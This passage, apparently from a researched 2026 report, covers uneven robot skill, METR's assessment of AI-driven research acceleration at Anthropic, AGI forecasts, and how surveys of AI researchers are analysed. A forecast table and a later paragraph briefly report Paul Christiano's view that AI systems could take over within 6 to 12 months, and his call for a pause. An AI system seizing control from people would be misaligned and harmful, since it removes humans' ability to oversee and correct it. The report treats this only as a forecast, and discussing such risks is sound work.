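Google DeepMind's results show how uneven robot skill still is. Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* gives the company's success rates for the model it released in July 2026. All but one of the rates in the table are for the humanoid robot Apollo.

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Unscrewing a light bulb | 92% |
| Precise insertion, with a two-armed robot | 89.6% |
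| Picking objects from a shelf | 76.3% |
| Picking objects from a table | 68.4% |
| Picking objects from the floor | 45.7% |
| Closing a rubbish bag | 44% |
| Screwing in a light bulb | 36% |

The robot probably succeeds much less often at screwing a bulb in than at unscrewing it because it first has to line up the thread, and a small error ruins the attempt. A person who can do one can nearly always do the other.

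Gemini Robotics 2.5 followed on 10 November. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that Apollo 2 robots sorted metal brackets into trays on working production lines in Hungary and Germany with 96% success. In the laboratory, the new model's success rates ranged from 30% higher than those of earlier versions to double them, depending on the task.

The factory figure is DeepMind's own and comes from a pilot, after several weeks of extra training. It shows that a robot can do one well-defined job in a real workplace, which is far from doing any job in any workplace. If the 96% applies to each bracket, the robot would get all ten brackets in a tray right about 66% of the time (0.96¹⁰) before correcting any mistakes. *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots* (UA.News, relaying Ars Technica) reports that DeepMind's Kanishka Rao expects the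 last 4% to be difficult. His colleague Carolina Parada said developers have to choose between maximum accuracy in particular situations and a broad range of tasks.

The best evidence that robots can work across varied tasks and settings comes from homes. In 2025 the π0.5 model carried out long cleaning tasks in homes that were not in its training data. A successor, described in *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), folded laundry with a type of robot for which it had no training examples of that task. These are real advances on earlier robots, which usually needed a separate program for each task and room. But the demonstrations don't establish how often a robot would succeed in an average kitchen.

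Some robot models perform much worse when researchers change small details. OpenVLA and the original π0 both scored above 90% on LIBERO, a popular simulated benchmark. When testers moved the objects slightly from their training positions, both fell to 0%, while π0.5 still scored 38% on one group of tasks. In another test, a new camera angle or starting pose cut success from about 95% to under 30%, and many models largely ignored the instruction. The models had apparently memorised movements for particular scenes.

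### Why robot data are scarce

People have been putting text on the internet for decades without intending to train AI, but nobody was recording robot movements in the same way. The standard way to collect robot data is teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through a task while it records its camera images and movements. Each hour of data takes an hour of a person's work and an hour of robot time. Recordings from one type of arm are only partly usable for another, and humanoids are especially expensive to steer.

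Developers are nevertheless collecting much more data. Physical Intelligence trained π0 on about 10,000 hours of recordings in 2024, LingBot-VLA used about 20,000 in early 2026, and *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) reports over 100,000. By comparison, a person would need about 400 million hours to read ten trillion tokens of text, 4,000 times the length of Xiaomi's recordings. LingBot-VLA's developers found that performance improved steadily as they increased the data from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, so more would probably help. Nobody knows how much data a robot needs for general competence.

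Simulation looks like the obvious solution because a computer can simulate thousands of robots at once and reset them instantly. DeepMind already relies on it. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) explains that Gemini 4 Argon builds a digital copy of a scene from camera recordings and generates thousands of simulated attempts. DeepMind combines these with demonstrations on real robots and 5,000 hours of touch data.

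Robot learning still needs real-world data because a simulator contains only the physics its developers put into it. Rigid blocks are fairly easy to simulate. A ribbon, a wet sponge or a half-full plastic bag is harder, because how it bends depends on friction and tiny differences in shape, and a robot that practises with the wrong friction learns the wrong grip. Few researchers measure how well success in simulation predicts success on a real robot. One project, SimplerEnv, found a strong correlation, but only after tuning its simulations to match two robot setups.

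Videos of people are plentiful but don't record how hard a hand is squeezing. Robots can also learn from their own attempts. Physical Intelligence combined this method with demonstrations and corrections from experts to train robots to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble boxes. On the hardest of these tasks, this more than doubled the work done per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Real attempts are slow, though, and someone has to reset the objects between them.

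### Does general AI need physical skill?

Much valuable work takes place entirely on a computer. A system could be an excellent lawyer, programmer and mathematician without being able to screw in a light bulb, just as a person with severe paralysis can be an excellent physicist. Poor robotics would therefore keep a system from counting as general AI only under definitions that include physical work, especially HLMI and the full automation of labour. It matters little for the Forecasting Research Institute's definition or the ten-ability score, which both largely exclude such work.

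LeCun would answer that robots' clumsiness is a symptom of lacking good world models. His 2022 paper suggests that world models may be the basis of common sense, so a system without good ones should also reason badly about matters unrelated to robots. The mathematical results of 2026 count against a broad version of this claim, because AI systems helped to prove major theorems without the physical understanding he describes. His argument remains plausible for jobs such as surgery, laboratory science and engineering, where even someone who only gives instructions has to foresee what materials and tools will do.

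Physical tasks also have time limits that office work usually lacks. A reasoning model can spend ten minutes on a proof, but a robot can't take that long to decide how to catch a falling cup. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, write that robots must time their decisions to the speed of the physical world as well as reason accurately about space.

LeCun has not softened his position. In March 2026, The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* quoted him as saying that language models would become more useful, especially for writing code, but that this was "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all". The Decoder reported that in May he wrote on LinkedIn that intelligence is shown by solving new problems without prior training. AMI raised $1.03 billion to pursue his alternative. Its chief executive,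 Alexandre LeBrun, said in Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* that the company was starting with fundamental research and was not the kind of start-up that releases a product in three months.

Demis Hassabis closed his keynote at Google's developer conference in May 2026 by saying that humanity was "standing in the foothills of the singularity". The Decoder reported that he believes AGI is possible within five years and that it will be "10 times the industrial revolution at 10 times the speed". He thinks general AI should eventually handle the physical world, and his company, Google DeepMind, is betting that models like Gemini can be part of the solution. It is building robots on top of Gemini instead of replacing it. Google DeepMind (2026) called its July robotics release a milestone towards "solving AGI in the physical world".

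## Whether AI can do the research that remains

LeCun's start-up and Google DeepMind disagree about how to give machines physical skill, but both treat it as a problem for researchers to solve. Other groups are doing the same with lasting memory and reliability. If AI systems can do much of this research themselves, the missing abilities may arrive sooner than the pace of past work suggests. The argument runs:

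1. The abilities that AI systems lack are problems that research can solve.
2. AI systems do a growing share of AI research.
3. Neither a shortage of computing power nor the need for human judgement will hold that research back.
4. Therefore the missing abilities may arrive sooner than past human progress suggests.

Premise 1 is plausible for most of the list, since people learn on the job and foresee a skid, and no known law of nature prevents a machine from doing either. But some abilities may require data that takes time to collect, as well as a better method. Robot developers need recordings of real movements, and a model can't learn from the outcome of a court case until there is a verdict. Faster research wouldn't make verdicts come sooner, though it might lead to a method that needs fewer cases.

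### From assistance to choosing the question

The second premise covers several kinds of work. A researcher can use AI as an assistant that writes code and suggests fixes while she runs the experiment. She can also give it a well-defined task, such as testing whether a certain change speeds up training. An AI could be excellent at such delegated tasks without being able to choose which questions deserve a team's time or recognise a result that matters.

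Anthropic rates AI's role in its AI research on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while people oversee it. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the share of the company's AI research at AL4 rose from below 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but it had not reached AL5 in any area Anthropic measured. About 30,000 agents were working at once on the company's most-used internal platform.

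The scale measures who does the work, not its value. Anthropic also acknowledges that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks.

### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, the company's engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code per day as in earlier years. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

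Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, uses the figure to argue that if the new code is as good as the old, a researcher's total output more than doubles under all the standard economic models.

Suppose a researcher spends half her time coding, and every result needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Even if coding became instant, she would have only twice as many hours for the other work, so her results and her code could at most double. An eightfold rise in code therefore doesn't fit this model. If extra code can partly replace other work, output might instead be √(code × other work). Eight times as much code, with other work unchanged, would then multiply output by √8, or about 2.8.

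Other people at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. The assumption about quality is the easiest to doubt. One reader replied that coding agents let people test more product ideas but they "find good ones about as often as before". If that is typical, much of the extra code goes into testing ideas that fail, and the gain in useful results is far smaller than the gain in code.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

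The best outside evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which METR published on 5 November. At the company's invitation, METR tried to find out whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, how much of the speed-up was due to AI, and what might stop it. METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October.

Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what it could see, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with key staff. The interviews excluded some particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information altogether. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown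 calls, research group says*, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

Several numbers from the assessment circulated in the press, and they measure different things.

| Figure | What it describes | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Growth of benchmark scores since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate | Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index |
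| About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR) | Pace of improvement on well-specified tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | METR's judgement of all the evidence |
| About 80% | Share of the current acceleration due to AI | METR's guess |
| About 12 times | Productivity that staff report with the best internal model | Informal polls and interviews |

The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 covers statistical uncertainty about the slope of one index. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is a judgement about the underlying pace, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that members of the team disagreed with each other.

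Anthropic had published a lower estimate, 1.7 times, when it released its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR got a higher figure by including unreleased Anthropic models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October. Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looks only at released models can still argue that there was one jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace.

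Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed the majority of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and to say whether they rested on removed material. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* includes a German translation of METR's warning that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal. METR adds that much of the removed evidence allowed several plausible interpretations, so even full access would not have settled the matter.

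Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He said the details were commercially sensitive and that other companies could use them to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research.

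Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so it had a commercial interest in making its research look fast. But in its August risk report, it had been more cautious than METR was. According to Benzinga (2026), the company did not yet believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research. METR compared the public and private versions of the report and concluded that the public one understated how much AI had sped up the research.

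### How much of the acceleration came from AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's speedup. Compute may still have mattered, because it was still growing, and a slowdown in that growth could slow progress.

The guess that AI caused 80% of the rise in pace has less support. METR says that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI's share grew later. Lifland, Halstead and their co-authors at the AI Futures Project calculate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. Simple arithmetic gives the same result. If the pace rose by 90% and AI caused 80% of the rise, AI added 72% to the old pace. If the pace rose by only 30% and AI caused just over half of the rise, AI added about 15%. If the pace tripled and AI caused 80% of the rise, AI added 160%. All three results are compatible with the uncertainty METR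 reports.

Progress has sped up before without AI doing much of the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models. METR's comparison period begins in March 2024, about six months before the first of those models came out. Part of Anthropic's later gain may therefore come from a better training method that people devised.

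The acceleration also looks smaller across the whole industry. The record on Epoch AI's public index rose by about 21 points between November 2025 and November 2026, from 153 to 174. The earlier pace was about 15 points a year, so the frontier moved roughly 1.4 times as fast. This rough comparison depends on two models and ignores a small change in Epoch AI's method. Public models lag behind the internal ones METR saw, which could account for some of the difference. Anthropic may also have improved faster than the frontier because it was catching up with OpenAI and Google, which held most of the records in 2025.

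METR lists reasons its estimate could be too high or too low. The index mainly covers tasks with checkable answers, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. But some growth rates were still rising in the autumn, and the index has sometimes understated gains in real-world impact.

Staff estimates add little to the evidence. METR considered the informal polls very weak, because people answered quickly and an individual's gain is not the same as the company's. In its earlier review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) also criticised the sample size and framing of the report's survey, and pointed out that its own research had found such answers poorly calibrated.

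A twelvefold gain for individuals can still mean only a twofold gain overall. If AI makes half of a project's work 12 times as fast but doesn't speed up the other half, such as meetings, decisions and waiting for experiments, the project takes 1/2 + 1/24 of the original time and finishes about 1.85 times as fast. The unchanged half then takes up nearly all of the project's time.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter meaning for claims that AI has multiplied productivity. A fourfold gain would mean that the company valued its current AI systems as much as having no AI but getting four hours of work from every technical employee in each hour. An employee who feels four times as fast at writing code may not have considered that comparison. According to the post, it is very unlikely that Anthropic's systems were worth that much.

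### Whether agents have research judgement

Agents still seem to lack much of the judgement that research needs. In METR's November tests, models designed AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful. Naam's task data also suggest that agents at OpenAI and Google can reliably finish only short tasks.

Anthropic also still needed people to do its research. METR heard that AI sped up research there mainly by assisting people. By McCandlish's summary, METR thinks AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. But METR saw some signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

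Poor judgement matters less where experiments are cheap and a program can score the results. This is true of much AI research, so it is a more promising field for automation than law or management. Several of the abilities that models still lack are harder to score, such as remembering what matters to a particular customer or behaving well over a month of unsupervised work.

Judgement also affects how much computing power research needs. If one experiment in 20 leads to an improvement, a laboratory has to run 20 experiments per success on average. Someone who can predict results well enough to succeed one time in five needs only a quarter as many. AI researchers call this skill research taste. If AI systems acquire it, they will ease the shortages of both good judgement and computing power. Otherwise, faster coding will lengthen the queue of experiments waiting for the same chips.

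### Whether the feedback sustains itself

Better AI speeds up research, and that research produces better AI. This loop is called recursive self-improvement when the systems need little or no human help. The loop can accelerate or fade, depending on how quickly the remaining problems get harder.

Suppose each generation of models makes research s times as fast as the previous generation did, but each new generation takes d times as much research to develop because the easier improvements have already been made. Each generation then takes d/s times as long to develop as the one before. If s is 1.7 and d is 2, that ratio is about 1.18, so progress slows even though AI keeps getting better at research. If d is 1.5 instead, the ratio is about 0.88 and progress speeds up.

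Even then, the acceleration can be gradual. If q is below 1 and the first generation takes a year, the whole series takes 1/(1 − q) years, which is about eight years when q is 0.88 and two when q is 0.5. In practice, something outside the formula, such as a shortage of chips or electricity, would stop the series early. A small error in either number can change the forecast by years or turn an acceleration into a slowdown.

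METR did not see strong diminishing returns at Anthropic, or evidence that algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments would seriously limit progress over the next 12 months. This supports premise 3, but METR's understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it has little confidence in its current view. Anthropic removed the detailed analysis from the public version. Twelve months is also a short period for a claim about problems that researchers have worked on for decades.

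### The forecasts of November 2026

The assessment changed some well-known forecasts within days. The AI Futures Project uses two milestones. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) exists when a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

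| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | SAR | Likely at some point in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | TED-AI | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 | Presumably the same |
| Mowshowitz | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | Later if companies or governments slow development |
| Paul Christiano | Takeover by AI systems | Possible within 6 to 12 months | Development continues at its present pace |
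| Dwarkesh Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 | AI systems soon automate AI research |

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) names METR's report as the largest single reason the AI Futures Project changed its timelines. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the member with the shortest timelines, had given a 50% chance of an SAR before 2029. His version of the project's model had also put the chance of a 1.7-fold acceleration by November below 4%. The 1.7-fold figure put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the project's AI 2027 scenario.

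The project made its new forecast by several methods. Extending recent gains in research taste gives an SAR in July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's automation levels gives late 2027, and extending the productivity gains that staff report gives mid-2028. The project also kept only the simulated futures from its existing model that reached a 1.7-fold acceleration by November 2026. Half of those had an SAR by February 2027. Also assuming an acceleration of only 1.2-fold in May pushed the dates later, because the growth was then less steep.

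The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of them rely on figures from Anthropic. An error in METR's assessment or something unusual about that company would therefore affect several at once. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt that any would change the main conclusions. They also could not determine why their earlier model had been wrong, and selecting only the futures it produces that match the latest figure does not correct the underlying problem.

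Extrapolating the automation levels is also risky because the two public figures for AL4 work, below 1% in February and 26% in August, are too few to establish the shape of the trend. A straight line through them reaches 100% in early 2028, while an S-shaped curve passes 90% in early 2027. Even at 100% AL4, people would still oversee the work, so that alone would not amount to an SAR.

Christiano, who has long worked on AI alignment, predicts very rapid progress soon, with a potential takeover by AI systems in 6 to 12 months, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Christiano wants developers to pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. His forecast is that a takeover could happen in that time, not that it probably will. It also doesn't commit him to a date by which AI will have every ability in the usual definitions of AGI, since a system might be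 dangerous because it is very good at hacking and research while still unable to fold laundry.

Patel's forecast is compatible with his complaint that current models can't learn the job of a video editor. He expects AI systems to automate AI research first, and then to help find the learning methods they lack. An SAR would not need to be a good video editor if it could do the research leading to one. This argument fails if good research itself requires learning on the job. Human researchers get better over years by remembering which ideas failed and why.

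Critics can accept METR's figures and still reject the inference that faster benchmark progress will lead to an SAR. METR's twofold estimate covers well-specified tasks, and choosing a research direction is much vaguer. METR says it is less sure how the acceleration carries over to broader and vaguer tasks.

Mowshowitz agrees that the forecasts moved in the right direction but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a possibility. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if, without a deliberate slowdown, nothing close to an SAR existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks many who changed their minds had ignored earlier evidence, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing similar gains for months. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, for instance, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

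## What experts agree on about the path

The forecasts of November 2026 came from a few people who write publicly about AI timelines. These forecasts may be right, but they don't show what the wider field believes. Thousands of AI researchers have answered surveys about the path to general AI, and news reports often present the results as a consensus.

A field has a consensus on a claim when the great majority of its members accept it, few reject it, and rewording the question barely changes their answers. A median is much weaker evidence of agreement. If five researchers expect general AI in 2028, 2031, 2045, 2100 and never, the median is 2045, but the other four all differ from it by more than a decade. A majority can also be as small as 51%. The views of the most famous researchers don't establish a consensus either. Demis Hassabis, who has a Nobel Prize, and Yann LeCun, who has a Turing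 Award, disagree about whether models like Gemini can be part of the solution.

### Who counts as an expert

AI Impacts, which has run the longest series of surveys, treats anyone who recently published at a leading AI venue as an expert. Its 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), went to authors from six conferences and journals, and 2,778 of them (15%) took part. The newest survey took place in December 2024 but came out only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies (10%). It analysed 1,580 of those replies after removing the ones from people it had invited by mistake.

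With response rates this low, the people who answer may differ from those who don't. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. To limit this kind of bias, AI Impacts pays respondents, sends many reminders and keeps the invitation vague, according to its *FAQ*. In 2023, about 95% of those who answered one question reached the end. The group also compared respondents with non-respondents and found that people who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely as the average invitee to respond. Those who did respond expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 11 years earlier than other respondents, so correcting for the imbalance would make the forecast slightly earlier. The survey's leader wrote the FAQ and is defending her own work, but most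 polls of AI researchers lack these checks.

According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks its sample probably under-represents laboratory staff because the leading companies publish less and less at the venues it draws from. These staff see unreleased models months before anyone else, so having too few of them may make the forecasts underestimate the speed of progress. But their salaries and shares depend on the success of the methods in question, which is a reason to want other opinions too.

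Cognitive scientists can help judge whether a model learns as efficiently as a child, because the comparison requires knowledge of how children learn. Most machine learning researchers have never studied children, and none of the surveys discussed here sampled cognitive scientists as a group.

AI researchers also lack expertise in other people's jobs, though HLMI and full automation depend on all jobs. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to name an occupation likely to be among the last for machines to take over. The most common category, with 91 answers, was computer and mathematical work, which includes the respondents' own profession. They may be right, or they may know more about the difficulties of research than about those of nursing.

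### The 76% who doubted "current approaches"

The best-known figure on whether today's methods are enough comes from a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% thought scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The survey drew 475 respondents from the AAAI community. Two-thirds gave academia as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. AAAI published the survey in March 2025 with a report by 24 experienced researchers (AAAI, 2025).

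AAAI gives no response rate in its description of the sample. Respondents also chose which topics to address, and a little over 55% answered the questions on reasoning. If a similar share answered the questions on AGI, the 76% amounts to about 200 people.

News outlets then changed the claim. TechSpot described it as doubt about "adding more computing power and data to current AI models". The Decoder's headline narrowed it to language models, while Gizmodo wrote that hundreds of researchers said the field was pursuing AGI the wrong way. A researcher could accept one version and reject another. For example, someone who thinks language models need one more component, such as lasting memory, would agree that scaling alone is insufficient but not that the field is pursuing AGI the wrong way.

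How to interpret the responses depends heavily on what respondents took "current approaches" to mean. Some may have pictured a bigger chatbot, and others everything that AI laboratories were doing. The panel worked on the report from summer 2024 to spring 2025, as the first reasoning models were appearing. Its chapter on reasoning mentions such models as a line of research, but nobody had yet seen an agent work for days.

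If "current approaches" meant more pretraining, the respondents' doubts look sensible. Progress sped up after developers added reasoning and much more reinforcement learning, which suggests that larger pretraining runs alone would have achieved less. But under that reading, the 76% figure has little bearing on the systems of December 2026, which already include those additions.

If the phrase meant neural networks trained on ever more data and tasks, it covers today's reasoning models and agents. GPT-6 Astra is still a pretrained network that OpenAI trained further by reinforcement learning. This broader reading fits the wording better, since the phrase mentions neither language models nor pretraining. It leaves the respondents' prediction open, although many of them might answer differently after the results of 2026. AAAI does not appear to have asked its members again.

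Many respondents seemed to think that current systems lacked symbolic techniques, which use explicit rules and logic instead of learned weights. Of those who answered AAAI's question on the subject, 61.8% said that human-level reasoning would require at least half of the techniques to be symbolic. It is hard to say whether events have proved them wrong. Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis relied on a language model and on Lean, a purely symbolic program that could count as half of the reasoning or as a tool, like a calculator, depending on the definition.

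The sample also skewed away from people whose job is to build AGI. Van der Weij points out that 77% of respondents prioritized an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly.

### A breakthrough needed, but perhaps soon

The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026, a month after GPT-6 Astra came out. All had written or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning, including preprints that had not been peer-reviewed. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not originally trained for.

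Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 52.4% of respondents thought AGI required a fundamental breakthrough, while 19.4% thought current methods were enough and 26.2% thought they might be. Some 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. Only 3.9%, or four people, thought it was impossible.

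In total, 68 of the 103 researchers thought that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, and 54 thought it needed a breakthrough. Those numbers add up to 122, so at least 19 people gave both answers. Most of them apparently didn't expect the need for a breakthrough to mean a long wait. Reports that cite the need for new ideas as evidence that AGI is far off overlook this position, which is also roughly Dwarkesh Patel's.

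The poll is weak evidence of what the field thinks. Playtech doesn't report the response rate or how Cybernews found the participants. Even a random sample of 103 would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the true share who think a breakthrough is necessary could be anywhere from 43% to 62%. If the participants volunteered, the error could be larger, and it couldn't be calculated.

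The AAAI and Cybernews surveys sampled different people and offered them different answer choices, so the gap between AAAI's 76% and Cybernews's 52% doesn't show that a quarter of the field changed its mind. A researcher who thinks scaling has a 30% chance of success could have chosen "unlikely" in the AAAI survey and "might be enough" in the Cybernews poll without changing her view.

### One event with two dates

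AI Impacts asks about the date of general AI in two ways, randomly assigning each respondent either the question about every task (HLMI) or the one about every occupation (full automation of labour). The table shows the year by which the combined forecast reaches a 50% chance. The first two rows come from Grace and colleagues and the last from Portfolio.

| Survey | HLMI | Full automation | Gap |
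|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The two definitions are nearly the same, so the dates should be close together. The gap between them looks like a very large framing effect, a change in people's answers caused by a question's wording and not its substance.

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap but suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about full automation had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, salespeople and AI researchers, and then a job likely to be among the last to go. Thinking about a specific occupation, such as surgeon, may bring to mind difficulties that the phrase "every task" does not. Respondents may also have thought of physical work only when they read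 about occupations, or may have imagined employers actually replacing their staff, although the question told them to consider only feasibility.

The format of the question itself affects the answers. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until an event would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of having happened. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 20 and either 40 or 50 years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the typical answers from the 2023 survey before any processing.

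| Median answer | HLMI | Full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (full automation) | 50% | 10% |

The typical respondent asked for a year gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 20 years, while the typical respondent asked for a probability gave it a 30% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 40. Half of those asked for the probability of full automation within 50 years put it at 10% or less. Depending on the wording, the survey's date for an even chance of general AI is therefore 2043, 2063, 2093, or well beyond 2073.

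Each person in the survey saw only one version of the question, so nobody contradicted themselves. But the researchers as a group can't have a settled opinion about the date if a change of wording moves it by decades. Anyone who quotes 2042 as the experts' date for general AI should add that the same survey gives 2098 for nearly the same thing, but few do. Adamczewski checked 20 academic works that cited the 2023 survey and found that seven gave at least one of the two dates. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

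The direction of change is more trustworthy than any of the dates, since AI Impacts has kept the questions almost identical. The HLMI date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060. It then moved 13 years earlier in a single year, around the time of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and another five years earlier by the end of 2024, to 2042. The date for full automation also moved earlier in both later surveys. However, the 2042 figure, published in September 2026, reflects opinions from December 2024 and predates nearly all the results of 2025 and 2026.

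*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), an older poll, reported a median forecast of an even chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050. AI Impacts' forecast of 2042 falls in the same range. This match isn't evidence of a lasting consensus, because the two projects used different samples and definitions, and the series moved by almost two decades in between.

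### How many answers become one curve

AI Impacts calculated the 2047 date from the answers of 1,714 people, using steps that someone else could reasonably have done differently.

Each person gave three points, for example a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 years and 90% within 50 years. AI Impacts fitted a smooth rising curve to each person's points to get their probability for every year, then averaged everyone's probabilities for each year. The published date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

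AI Impacts fitted its curves using a gamma distribution, whose shape depends on only two numbers, so they generally can't pass through all three points. Adamczewski found that some individual curves fitted badly, but replacing them with curves that matched every point barely changed the overall result.

The method of combining the curves matters much more. Averaging the years would not work, because a few people gave enormous numbers. The average answer for an even chance of HLMI was 1,310 years, while the median was 20. The remaining options are to take the average or the median of the probabilities.

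Suppose three researchers give general AI a 5%, 10% and 90% chance of arriving by 2050, and a 20%, 95% and 99% chance by 2100. The average rises from 35% to about 71%, and the median from 10% to 95%. The average is higher than the median for 2050 because one optimist raises it, and lower for 2100 because one sceptic reduces it. The median doesn't depend on how extreme those two answers are, so it makes the group look more certain than the average does. Adamczewski found this pattern for every milestone he plotted.

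He also proposed pooling the answers about tasks and occupations with equal weight, since both describe much the same event. The table compares his result with the original method's.

| Method, 2023 survey | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, average | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation, average | 2051 | 2110 (2116 in the published paper) | 2843 |
| Both pooled, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

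Using the same survey answers, the pooled method makes the 50% date for HLMI 26 years later, at 2073, and the 80% date for full automation more than 700 years earlier. Adamczewski doesn't claim that 2073 is the right date. He has very little confidence that the median is better than the average, and only moderate confidence in pooling. Pooling makes sense if respondents understood the two questions to mean the same thing. If they had different events in mind, the pooled date describes neither event.

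His advice to publish the spread of opinion is easier to accept. A quarter of the experts put the chance of automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. Opinion on full automation by 2080 or 2100 formed two clusters, one near zero and one near certainty, so an average of about 50% would describe a view that hardly anyone holds.

Confidence intervals can hide this disagreement. Grace and colleagues explain that the interval around the average narrowed between 2022 and 2023 because the sample was larger. This made their estimate of the average more precise, but individual forecasts had not converged.

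### Statements that experts write together

Experts can also negotiate a text that all of them accept. Such a text measures something different from a survey, because people who disagree about probabilities can still agree on a sentence that is vague or cautious enough.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is the broadest example. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The report describes a slowdown, steady progress and a sharp acceleration as all plausible up to 2030. Optimists and sceptics can both accept that, and it is useful for governments because it rules out confidence in any one outcome. But the report gives no probabilities, so it doesn't show which outcome most contributors think is most likely.

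In a September 2026 paper, 22 researchers went further, writing that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, according to Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study*. Someone who doubts the date can still accept that such extrapolations exist, so the paper is good evidence that a mixed group takes the possibility seriously, but not that its members expect it. Signing such papers is also voluntary, so they leave out people who disagree.

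### Where the field agrees and where it divides

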